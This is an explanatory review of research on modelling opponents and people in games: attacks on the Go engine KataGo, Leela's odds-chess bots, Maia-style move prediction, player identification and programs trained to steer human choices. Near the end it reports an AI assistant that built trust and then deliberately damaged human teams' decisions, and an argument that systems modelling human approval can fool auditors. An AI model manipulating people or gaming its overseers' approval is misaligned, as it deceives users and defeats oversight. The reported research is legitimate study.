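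Both attackers that beat KataGo, a superhuman engine, play Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. A novice on the research team beat both, and the ring attacker held a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. In the server games it modelled its human opponents as KataGo without search, so the comparison slightly favours the humans. Wang and colleagues doubt that a correct model of them would have helped much, since the attackers often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

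### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using only 32 visits. But after further training against the new network, the attacker won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would hold:

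- More training on attack positions. They attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had at least twice as much of this training.
- Repeated rounds of attack and defence. Over nine rounds, a victim trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved victim.
- A different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, whose layers combine information from nearby points. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. The researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant points directly.

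New attackers beat all three. The last column compares the computation used to train each attacker, including any earlier version it started from, with that used to train its victim.

| Victim | Attack | Victim visits | Attacker wins | Attacker's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
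| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents it from recapturing. The other attackers used new variants of the ring, which differ in the ring's size or the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to stop, but a victim that had learned to handle one kind of ring often failed against another.

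The 467% mostly reflects how little training the transformer had, rather than a success for the transformer. The attacker started from the original ring attacker and needed about 409 more GPU-days of training, while the transformer had trained for 563. Even without that extra training, the original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an opponent that misevaluates rings in the same way is unlikely to attack them.

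The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round victim at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, training the victims against known attacks also took only one-eighteenth as much computation as training the attackers. But a developer has to release a fixed engine, and the next attacker's makers can then train against it for as long as they can afford to.

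Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that doesn't depend on the attacker's resources. A system is "human-robust" if there is no point at which an ordinarily skilled person could take over and reliably get a substantially better result. None of the defended programs met this standard, since an amateur could have stopped every one of these attacks.

### Attackers that have to stay rational

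Go is a zero-sum game, so a successful attack always exposes something the victim could have done better. This is not necessarily true when two programs share a goal, because an attacker rewarded for its partner's failure can refuse to do its part, and the partner learns nothing from that.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) solves this by requiring the attacker's strategy to be a best response to at least one strategy that a partner might use. In one example, a small cooperative game, the attacker has an option that makes both players lose a point whatever the victim does. An unrestricted attacker always picks that option, but it is never a best response, so a rational attacker has to look for a reasonable choice that the victim handles badly. The victim then learns to mix its two actions equally, which earns it at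 least 0.5 on average against any rational partner.

Lauffer and colleagues enforce this rule during training by giving the attacker a separate practice partner, called a manipulator. The attacker learns only to score well with the manipulator. The manipulator uses opponent shaping, the technique behind LOLA, to steer the attacker towards strategies that work with it but fail with the victim.

They tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks work in the same kitchen for a shared score. Programs trained with some earlier methods blocked the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. The rational attacker found a more useful weakness. One victim scored 240 with a copy of itself, but it relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise. When the attacker moved counterclockwise, which is sensible with a partner who does the same, the score fell to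 4.6.

Evidence is mixed on whether training with such attackers makes programs more robust. In a coin-collecting game, a program trained by self-play scored 0.16 against one rational attack, while a program trained alongside a rational attacker scored 0.84. Against a different attack, the self-play program scored 0.96 and the other scored 0.85. The method doesn't give Go engines a new defence, because Go is a zero-sum game, and in such games the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

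### Who bears the danger

The programs that attacked KataGo learned to beat a much stronger player. Like other programs that model only their opponent's moves, they gained no new way to resist their operators. The danger is to people who rely on KataGo, such as a student who trusts its estimate that it has a 99% chance of winning. Such a mistake does little harm in a board game, but Wang and colleagues point out that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could be disastrous.

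An engine's record against ordinary opponents is weak evidence of whether it can be attacked this way. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did. A program's owner can run the same kind of attack before a rival does, as Wu's use of the attack games shows. However, Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that this would leave other weaknesses in place.

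Keeping the program private helps, because the attackers need a copy to query. Wang and colleagues' ring attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two engines it had never trained against, though even the best human players almost never beat them. But secrecy is much weaker protection against a person who has understood the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it nine free stones at the start, and other players have since used ring attacks against FineArt, a closed engine from the Chinese company Tencent. Knowing that these engines misjudge rings worked against more opponents than the attacker's detailed model of one engine did.

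The attackers also depend on a victim that never changes. The ring attacker trained for about a million games against fixed versions of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a victim that kept updating during an attack might be harder to beat. People are harder to attack this way because nobody can run a copy of a person on any position they like, and a person who loses a ring of stones once can watch for the same attack in later games.

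## Adding a model of how people play

Chess players leave detailed records of how they play. The free site Lichess adds roughly 100 million games a month to its public database, as Keren notes in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026). Programmers can train a network on such games to predict people's moves. More simply, they can program an engine to assume only that its opponent will make mistakes, which is enough for it to beat grandmasters after starting without a rook.

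### Starting a piece down

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without a piece, usually a knight, a rook or the queen. An engine that assumes perfect replies plays badly with these odds. Without a queen, almost every line loses against perfect play, so the search gives little basis for choosing positions that people find hard over ones they find easy.

Leela Chess Zero has a setting for this called contempt. Its network predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The operator enters a rating and a rating difference, and Leela shifts the predictions in favour of the stronger player before the search uses them. For games without a knight, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* suggests a rating of 2700 and a difference of 250 points. The setting doesn't change the network's move probabilities, so it needs a search of at least 10,000 positions to work as intended.

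Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that contempt suits odds chess because keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best move. Leela often has to make its position even worse, for instance by giving up two more pawns, to get any chance of winning.

Contempt worked less well as the handicap grew, partly because the ordinary network had learned from games that began with all the pieces. The network seemed to "hallucinate" a missing bishop back onto the board, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*.

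### Freezing the opponent's replies

Searching more positions also helped Leela's odds bots only up to a point, after which they played worse. Joshi reports that the operators therefore limited the search to about 800 positions per move when the bot started without a queen, and 20,000 when it started without a knight. In a longer search, the imagined opponent finds stronger replies, until it plays far better than the real one.

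Search-contempt, Joshi's solution, treats the two sides differently:

- On the engine's own turns, the search follows the move with the largest Q + U, as AlphaZero's does.
- On the opponent's turns, it does the same until the position has had L visits, where L is a limit that the programmer sets. After that it draws each reply at random, with probability

P(reply) = visits to that reply when the limit was reached / L

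The engine's own play keeps improving as the search goes on, but the opponent's mix of replies stays fixed.

As an invented example, suppose L is 10 and the engine is considering a trap. After ten visits, the search has tried the opponent's greedy capture seven times and a quiet defence three times. The capture is worth 0.6 to the engine and the defence −0.2. Search-contempt then freezes the proportions of the replies, so the trap is worth 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.36, however long the search runs. Ordinary search would give the defence more and more visits, and the trap's value would fall towards −0.2. If a safe alternative is worth 0, ordinary search eventually chooses it, while search-contempt sets the trap.

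Joshi compared the two methods in games without a queen against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The drawback appears when the opponent plays better than the frozen replies. In one of Joshi's test games, Leela played against itself with L set to 5. White advanced a pawn instead of making a rook move that would have kept the game level. The network initially evaluated the new position at 0.004, almost exactly even. The position's true value for White was about −0.82, close to a certain loss.

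Search-contempt favors positions like this, which look fine at first but prove bad on closer inspection. Joshi suggests that training on them could make engines less vulnerable to the kind of attack Wang and colleagues used against KataGo, but has not tested this.

### What the network and the search each added

The odds bots improved in 2024, when the developers gave them a specially trained network, and again in February 2025, when the bots began to use search-contempt. According to Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, the network learned from games in which the old contempt version, playing without a knight, faced an engine that emulates strong human play. Joshi puts the number of training games at about 200,000, less than 1% of what AlphaZero needed.

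Two matches at knight odds suggest how much the special network added. In March 2024, Leela used an ordinary network with contempt and scored 1.5 out of 6 against the grandmaster David Navara. In December, it used the special network and scored 8 out of 10 against Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports these scores, both from games of three minutes plus two seconds a move. These are few games, but a much larger sample supports the same conclusion. In January 2025, before search-contempt, a post in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) gave the bot's score at that speed as 137.5 to 2.5 against opponents rated 2600 to 2800 on Lichess.

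For the search, Joshi reports a gain of about 150 Elo points against people online. The rook-odds bot gives further evidence, because its network stayed the same for a year while changes to the search improved its play. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives two sets of results for this bot with both changes in place:

| Opponents | Time for each player | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance rating |
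|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| Club players to international masters | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

A performance rating estimates players' strength from their results and their opponents' ratings. The slower games were supervised and played for prize money in November 2025, so they are better evidence than casual online games. Leela itself played them at blitz speed, up to 12 at once, on one home computer. Nobody beat it with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's scale, and some players lost with accuracies of 90% to 92%. But the gap of almost 600 points between the two performance ratings shows how much the fast results depend on people running short of time.

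The newest figures come from a public challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (March 2026). Leela started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without one knight. The project offered titled players $300 for a winning score over 30 games in a row. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. The bot had no network trained for this handicap and used one trained for rook odds, so what the network had learned was not specific to one missing piece.

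### An opponent with an error rate

A psychological model is an opponent model that represents human traits such as skill, habits, biases or beliefs. Leela's contempt setting represents only skill, as a single number. Search-contempt represents even less, since its limit only sets how carefully the imagined opponent looks before moving. Both in effect add an error rate, and neither represents nerves, tiredness or a particular person's habits.

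The imagined opponent in search-contempt also makes Leela's own first-glance mistakes, which may differ from the mistakes people make. The two kinds seem to overlap a good deal, and the special network may help because it trained against an imitation of human play. According to a post in the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), the odds bots do far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games, but their advantage is probably smaller against traditional engines.

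Leela also plays as if its opponent were good enough to score 50% despite the handicap, which can be wrong. Because of this assumption, it often allows a draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. In Jerusalem, weaker players accepted these draws, while stronger ones played on. As a result, Leela's performance rating was higher against titled players (2417) than against the whole field.

### Predicting what a person will play

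In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) asked what a person of a given rating would play in each position. Chess sites had for years imitated weak players by limiting how far ahead Stockfish, a strong engine, could look. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that these weakened engines matched human moves only 33% to 41% of the time. All of them predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, even the versions meant to play like beginners.

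The chess program Maia uses a network like AlphaZero's but learns from human games instead of self-play. It has nine versions, one for each 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games. Maia matched people's moves between 46% and 52% of the time, and each version did best on players near its own rating. Maia predicts moves without tree search. Adding even a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the search corrects mistakes that people make.

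The nine versions' predictions were often inconsistent with each other. One version could predict that players would find the right move, the next that slightly better players would miss it, and the third that even better players would find it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The opponent's rating can matter because people may play more cautiously against someone stronger. In 27% of a random sample of positions, the probability that Maia-2 assigned to the correct move rose steadily with rating, compared with 1% for the original Maia.

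Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present in *Chessformer*, represents a rating as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for the weakest player and one for an engine-level player:

e(k) = (1 − k/5000) × e(weak) + (k/5000) × e(strong)

A player rated 1500 is therefore 70% "weak" and 30% "strong". Monroe and colleagues compared several models on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games:

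| Model | Parameters | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, version nearest the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces Allie, which also models how long people think and when they resign. Unlike Maia, Allie gains slightly from search, though its method adjusts how much it searches to the predicted thinking time.

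No model can reach 100% on this test, because people with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. If 60% of them play one move and 40% another, the best possible guess is right 60% of the time. A program that always played the more common move would get the highest score, but its moves would vary less than those of the people it imitates. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises accuracy as a measure for this reason.

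Monroe and colleagues, like McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg before them, also removed from their test data any moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, when people often play almost at random.

### Moves without motives

*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a move. Maia can give a blunder a high probability without distinguishing a player who overlooked the opponent's reply from one who saw it and panicked.

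Resendez Prado (2026), in *Ailed*, adds a simulated mood to a program that plays like a person. After every move, the program calculates a number between −100 (stressed) and +100 (overconfident) from features of the board, such as the material balance, the safety of its king and how many of its pieces are under attack. The number then reshapes the move probabilities in several steps, the most important of which is

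new probability ∝ (old probability)^α

where α is 0.5 under full stress, 1 when calm and 2 at full overconfidence. If three moves start at 60%, 30% and 10%, stress changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%, and overconfidence to 78%, 20% and 2%. A stressed program therefore plays unlikely moves more often.

Over 12,414 games against a version of Maia-2 set to a rating of 1100, the program's score fell from 50.8% to 30.1% under stress. Resendez Prado acknowledges that no human subjects took part. The experiment shows that the formula makes a program play worse when its mood number is low, but not that people under stress play this way. The number also represents the program's own mood, so an engine can't use it to tell whether its opponent is upset.

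### Imitating one person

Thousands of players can share a rating, so *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) continued Maia's training on the games of a single player. This made it 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate at predicting that player's moves. According to *Matilda* (2026), the method needs at least 5,000 games per player, and with about 1,000 it is ineffective and often does worse than the ordinary Maia.

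Few people have 5,000 recorded games, but newer methods need far fewer. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) presents Maia4All, which replaces Maia-2's description of a rating group with a description of one player. Its developers first train it on prototype players with about 2,500 games each. A second network then compares a new player with the prototypes to find a good starting description. *Matilda* reports that this makes individual predictions possible from about 20 games.

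Companies already sell bots that imitate particular players. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) mentions Play Magnus, named after the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, and the personalised bots on Chess.com, whose methods are undisclosed. It also describes a system trained on about 244 million games by 47,800 Lichess players, mostly amateurs. *Amadeus* (2026) withholds all the games that a group of people played among themselves and builds a model of each person from their other games. It then has the models play one another and compares the results with the withheld games.

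Wang and colleagues' attackers practised against a copy of their opponent. A model of an individual player is a rough version of such a copy. If it predicts each move correctly 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get ten moves in a row right only 0.6% of the time, so a trap that needs ten exact replies will almost always fail. The model can be much more useful for choosing an opening that the player handles badly, because that depends on a general tendency rather than an exact sequence of moves.

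Someone could also run a bot that imitates another player's style and pass off its games as that player's own. To be convincing, the bot would need to reproduce the player's habits as well as their most likely moves, such as how they use the clock and how often they vary their choices. But in an online game, the opponent sees little besides the moves and the clock.

### Recognising a player by their moves

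The habits that make a player easier to predict also make them easier to identify. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, identified players with a method borrowed from voice recognition. Their network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers. Training makes the lists similar for games by the same player and different for games by different players. Averaging a player's lists over many games gives a profile, and the program identifies an unknown player by finding the known profile closest to theirs.

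The researchers trained the network on 63.7 million Lichess games by 16,181 people. In the main test, they gave it 100 games by an unknown player and 100 by each of 2,844 candidates, and it identified the right person 98% of the time. Much of this accuracy came from openings, which players memorise and repeat. A simple comparison of opening moves reached 93%. When the researchers removed the first 15 moves of every game, the simple method's accuracy fell to 24% and the network's to 86%. The network did equally well on players who were not in its training data.

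The other results show how far the method reaches:

- Among all 41,184 players in the full dataset, without the opening moves, it was right 54% of the time.
- Among 2,157 top-ranked players it was right 31% of the time, although it had trained only on amateurs.
- Among players rated around 1900 it was right 92.6% of the time, so it doesn't work merely by telling strong players from weak ones.

These tests were easier than identifying a stranger, because the right person was always among the candidates and the two sets of games were random samples from the same account. Someone who uses a second account to try out new ideas may play differently there. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues split a person's games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two profiles were on average as far apart as those of different people. A player who wants to stay anonymous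 can make identification harder by changing openings, though this takes effort and gives no guarantee.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues worry most about privacy. Their method could link accounts that someone wants to keep separate, and reveal when that person is online or what they are preparing. The researchers expect that players would be surprised by how few games it needs to identify them. Being recognised at chess is seldom serious, but the same approach could apply to any record of repeated decisions. They name speech, driving and phone location data as more sensitive cases, and note that people with little power often need anonymity most.

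The danger here comes from what the people who hold the profiles choose to do with them, not from anything the program does by itself.

### Teaching, practice and cheating

Maia's developers built it mainly to help people learn. An ordinary engine shows a beginner the best move, which may depend on a calculation the beginner could never make. A model of several rating levels can show which mistakes players tend to stop making next, and Maia-2's smoother predictions help with this. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict blunders, defined as moves that lower the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. A teacher could use it to pick positions where a particular student is likely to blunder.

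Chess players can choose an opponent that makes human mistakes, or a very strong one that starts without its queen. Leela's odds bots had played more than a million games by December 2025. This is a large benefit to weigh against the risks, because a bot that exploits human error does not harm people who have asked for a difficult game.

Models of human play may also help catch cheats. Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair play rules, according to Keren. A detector can compare a player's suspicious moves with the moves people of the same rating usually make, or with the player's own earlier games. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* suggests using a simple accuracy threshold to spot games that none of its known players could have played.

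Detection is hard because a careful cheat needs very little help. Keren ran games between two copies of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500, and let a full-strength copy advise White. White scored 0.51 on average without help, counting a draw as half a point. One well-timed piece of advice raised this to 0.71 and two raised it to 0.82, while one at a random moment made almost no difference. The gains may differ for human cheats, because the players were engines and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's results cast doubt on whether weakened engines make mistakes the way people do.

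A single brilliant move is weak evidence of cheating. If every position offered one strong move that players of a certain rating find 3% of the time, an honest player of that rating would find about one such move in a 40-move game. Models that predict human moves could also help a cheat, who could get several good moves from an engine and play the one a person would be most likely to find. *Matilda* already combines the parts needed to disguise cheating this way: a network that predicts human moves, an engine's search and a profile of individual style.

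## From predicting people to influencing them

A program like Maia, which predicts a chess player's next move, does not influence that move. To influence people, a program also needs control over something that affects their choices, and a training signal that rewards it for using that control. Developers can supply both by first fitting a model to records of what people chose and what they had seen and received beforehand. They then train a second program to select the model's inputs, and reward it when the model's predicted choices move towards a target. If the model is accurate enough, the same inputs should also move real people's choices towards that target.

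In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tried this on volunteers in three simple tasks. They call the second program an adversary, although they trained one of their adversaries to make a game fairer.

### The learner model and the adversary

The model of people, which Dezfouli and colleagues call the learner model, is a small recurrent neural network. Such a network carries a list of numbers, its internal state, from one step to the next. At each step it takes in the person's last choice, the reward that followed and whatever is now on the screen. It updates its state and outputs a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

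−Σ log π(a)

Here, a is a choice that someone made, and π(a) is the probability that the network assigned to it. Dezfouli and colleagues used tiny networks, with between 3 and 10 recurrent units depending on the task.

They then froze the learner model and trained the adversary against it, much as Wang and colleagues trained their attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than anyone could run with volunteers.

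In the experiments with real people, the learner model stopped making choices and only kept track. It received each person's actual choices and updated its state, and the adversary used that state to decide what to do next. (In one of the tasks the adversary worked without this information.)

### Two squares

The first task comes from Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A person chooses between a left and a right square 100 times, and each time sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares hold a reward. It tries to make the person prefer one square, the target. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, so it can't simply reward the target and never the other square.

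The adversary must give both squares 25 rewards, but it can still favor the target because people see a reward only if they choose the square that holds it. Suppose it places all its rewards on trials where the learner model gives the target a 90% chance of being chosen. The person will then see, on average, 22.5 of the target's rewards and only 2.5 of the other square's.

People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The learner model chose it 76.4% of the time, so people were somewhat harder to steer than the model. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those in the test.

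In simulated games, the adversary rewarded the target square steadily at the start. Once the simulated player preferred the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing it, and rewarded the target only now and then to save its budget. If the player switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated player tended to go straight back to the target after trying the other square without success, so the adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after the player had left it.

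These tactics depended on a model of the right kind of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, which got that algorithm to choose the target 73.4% of the time. The same adversary reached only 58.1% against the model of people, and the adversary trained on people reached 55.2% against a model of Q-learning. In both cases, switching the learner removed more than two thirds of the effect.

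Dan and Loewenstein introduced the task as a competition to test whether numerical models of choice would influence people better than general psychological principles. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* reports that the most successful approach used a numerical model. Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math* identifies the model as CATIE and reports that it beat both Q-learning models and the psychological strategies.

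### Errors and trust

In the second task, people pressed the space bar when they saw one shape and held back when they saw another. Nine in ten of the 350 trials called for a press. The adversary controlled only the order of the trials and received no information about how each person was responding. It put more of the "hold back" trials towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out, probably because a cluster would have made people more careful.

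The third task is a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and can give any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount given, and the trustee can repay 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

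| Task | People who supplied training data | People who faced the adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target 70% of the time |
| Pressing or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | Earned more than a random trustee or the fair adversary |
| Trust, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with either of the others |

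The selfish adversary made large repayments at first, which encouraged people to invest, then cut the repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. Garcia Segura and colleagues' language model shaped its opponent similarly, by cooperating early and then withdrawing.

The fair adversary also had to win people's trust. An investor who hands over nothing keeps all 20 units, and the trustee gets none. If the investor hands over 10, the trustee gets 30, and both end up with 20 if the trustee returns a third of that. The fair adversary therefore also repaid generously in the early rounds, when investments were small, to encourage larger ones.

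### How much the adversary knew

These programs have nothing resembling general knowledge. In the two-squares task, the adversary's inputs were the learner model's state and predictions, the trial number and the count of rewards already placed. It had four outputs, one for each way of rewarding or not rewarding the two squares. It had no language and no information about who the person was. A narrow system can therefore influence people if its outputs reach them and its training rewards the influence, though, like AlphaZero, it still can't plan against its operators.

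The effects were also modest, and the setting favoured the adversary. The volunteers were playing for cents, and in the two-squares task their only information came from the faces that the adversary controlled. Dezfouli and colleagues also point out that the learner model is fitted to ordinary play, so its predictions could be poor if the adversary pushes people into situations that ordinary play never produced. They propose retraining the model on people's responses to the adversary and repeating the process.

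*Learning to Lie* (2025) reports a later experiment in which an AI assistant cooperated with human teams for ten rounds, then tried to damage their decisions for the next 15. The assistant used a model of people learned from data against 13 teams, and a model based on a theory of human cognition against the other 12. Both groups did worse than their first ten rounds predicted, but the drop was statistically significant only with the learned model. The assistant also did significantly more damage with that model than with the other. Like the results from the swapped adversaries in the two-squares task, this suggests that the quality of the model matters, though the evidence is thin with so few teams.

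People can also adapt to attempts to influence them. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which people shared a simulated road with an autonomous car that used a fixed model of human drivers to influence them. The car's influence faded over repeated encounters, and people yielded to it less. People have much less opportunity to adapt in a game of 100 quick choices than on a commute.

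### Learning influence from recordings

Dezfouli and colleagues needed a simulated person to train their adversary. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained a program without one, using a fixed set of recordings of people playing a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked together.

The method is a form of Q-learning that uses only recorded steps. It lowers its estimates for actions missing from the recordings, because it can't try them out and might otherwise favour an action only because its estimate was too high.

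This can produce tactics that nobody in the recordings used. Suppose a soup is worth 40 points if the human partner delivers it, and people who find a plate beside them pick it up and deliver a soup half the time. A plate beside the partner is then worth about 20 points. In a different recording, a player puts a plate down near the partner by mistake and gains nothing from it. Q-learning values an action by the best that can follow from it, so it also gives this mistake a value of about 20. The program can now put plates down on purpose. (The numbers are invented.)

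Hong and colleagues' program did something very close to this. In one test, soups counted double if the program's human partner delivered them. The program left a plate on the counter near the partner and went to fetch ingredients, and the partner dropped an onion to plate the soup. The researchers checked the 25 recordings and found parts of this sequence, but never all of it together.

A second version also estimated the partner's current strategy from their recent behaviour. In this test, tomato soup was worth double. The program stood in its partner's way when they headed for the onions and moved aside once they turned to the tomatoes.

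Ten people played with the programs, and in both tests Hong and colleagues' methods scored higher on average than imitating the recorded players. Their programs might just have been better at cooking, so the researchers also paired the programs from the tomato test with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the programs then scored about the same, which is good evidence that the advantage with people came from changing what those people did. The finding that teams earned more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100 is less convincing, since it takes time to cook the first soup.

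Whether this kind of influence is welcome depends on what the program is scored on. Blocking someone's way to the onions helps them if they would rather earn the tomato bonus, but works against them if they have a good reason to want onions. Hong and colleagues call influence "a double-edged sword", and cite recommender systems as a case where pursuing the wrong objective has wasted people's time and increased polarisation.

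### A better partner

Modeling people can make a program a better partner even if it isn't trying to change them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why self-play prepares a program poorly for teamwork. In one of their examples, a program chooses its moves on the assumption that the other player will reply well. In a competitive game, it picks a move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, it picks a move that would lead to 8 points for both players, but both get 1 when its partner blunders. The program can therefore end up with less than it planned for if it overestimates a partner, but not if it overestimates an opponent.

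Carroll and colleagues built the simplified Overcooked that later researchers used, with five kitchen layouts. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained a program to cook alongside that network. Sixty people each played with this program, one trained by self-play, or one trained with a population of other programs.

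The program trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Over the whole study, it scored higher than each of the others by a statistically significant margin. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the programs trained without human data tended to stick to one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The program trained with the model sometimes kept to its own route and sometimes followed the person's.

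The human model didn't adapt to its partner as people do, and in two kitchens it imitated people very poorly. A poor model can even be worse than none. When Carroll and colleagues gave one to a program that planned its moves instead of learning them, the program got stuck in loops.

They also considered that the imitation might have helped by behaving more erratically than a self-play partner, which would prepare the program for a wider range of situations whether or not the imitation resembled people. They thought this unlikely, because training with a population of programs should have had the same effect and didn't. But the population may not have been varied enough, so variety may still account for part of the benefit. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with a program trained to cope with several conventions, and in the ring-shaped kitchen it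 scored higher than an expert human partner did.

Training a program with partners of varied skill is not enough if people want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and is trying to make tomato soup. A partner program that had trained only with programs pursuing the game's score put onions in the pot, and the mixed soup was worth nothing. A program that had learned about such preferences could have helped the player make tomato soup.

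### The case for leaving people out

In the 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI argue that researchers should put more effort into safe AI that doesn't model people. They were concerned with future general systems rather than cooking games. They use "human model" broadly, for any model of human behaviour, thinking or approval.

Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument is about audits. Suppose a city asks an AI system to design its transport network, and officials inspect the design before anything is built. Their approval is useful evidence because good designs usually look better than bad ones. But if the system has a model of what officials approve of, it can aim for their approval instead of a good design. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

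Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and officials approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good. If the system learns to make bad designs look better, so that officials approve 60% of them, only 60% of the approved designs are good. This happens even though the officials are as careful as before and the system is no worse at designing networks.

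Leaving out the human model doesn't remove this problem entirely, because developers who keep fixing a system until its designs look right are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is much weaker, because it acts only when someone inspects a design, while a system with a human model can optimise for approval all the time.

None of the experiments tests this argument. *Learning to Lie* comes closest, but its assistant's goal was to do damage, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant worry about systems built to please people. A direct test would give inspectors designs from two equally capable systems, only one of which had learned from human approval, and count how many bad designs from each the inspectors approved.

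Their second argument is that bugs do more harm in a system that has information about people. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, a puzzle solver gets puzzles wrong, while a system that represents human preferences might pursue whatever people want least. They add that if a system cares about human values, outsiders can threaten those values to control it. They also mention that a detailed enough simulation of a person could suffer.

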